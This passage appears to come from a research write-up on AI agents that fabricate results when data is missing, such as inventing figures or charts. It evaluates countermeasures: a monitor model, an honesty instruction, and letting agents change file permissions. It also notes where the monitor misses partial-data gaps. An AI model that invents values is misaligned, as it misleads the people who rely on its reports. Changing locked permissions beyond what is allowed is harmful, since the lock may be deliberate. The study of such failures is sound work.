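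That second chance matters because it lets an agent recover when the monitor mistakenly rejects a good answer. An early version of the monitor simply asked a language model whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

Correct answers could rise because every task in the experiment had another route to the solution. An agent that stopped inventing a figure could find the real one. If the clinic's damaged file were the only copy, the monitor could at best turn a fabricated chart into an error message, so honest failures would rise by as much as fabrications fell. The monitor also used a stronger model than any of the agents did, so some of the improvement may have come from its better advice rather than its checks.

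One agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave fewer correct answers with the monitor. Its fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points and its rate of correct answers by 5.7, so its rate of honest failures rose by 12.6. If nobody catches the fabrications, this trade is worthwhile under the simple cost model when acting on a false result does at least 1.8 times as much harm as an honest failure, and at the clinic it does 40 times as much.

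Giving an agent the means to repair a fault can also reduce honest failures. The researchers normally stopped agents from changing the permissions on a locked file. When they lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the smallest Llama model reached only 4.2%. But doing this in general would be dangerous, because somebody may have locked the file on purpose.

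The instruction to be honest was much simpler. It told agents to say when data was unavailable and never to invent a value they had not obtained from a tool. Fabrication fell by 3.6 points and correct answers by only 0.7, so most of the additional honest failures replaced fabrications. The instruction helped most when the agent received an explicit error. After a permission denial, for example, fabrication fell from 15% to 6%.

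It did not help with partial data, where fabrication went from 38% to 40%. An agent can report missing data only if it notices the gap. The monitor had a similar problem. It activated only after an error, and partial data produced none, so it never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. Fabrication fell only to 32.1%.

To catch this kind of failure, a tool needs something to compare the data with, such as a count of appointments from the clinic's booking system. If the system lists 1,000 appointments and the tool has read only 500, one line of code can stop the analysis and report that half the rows are missing.
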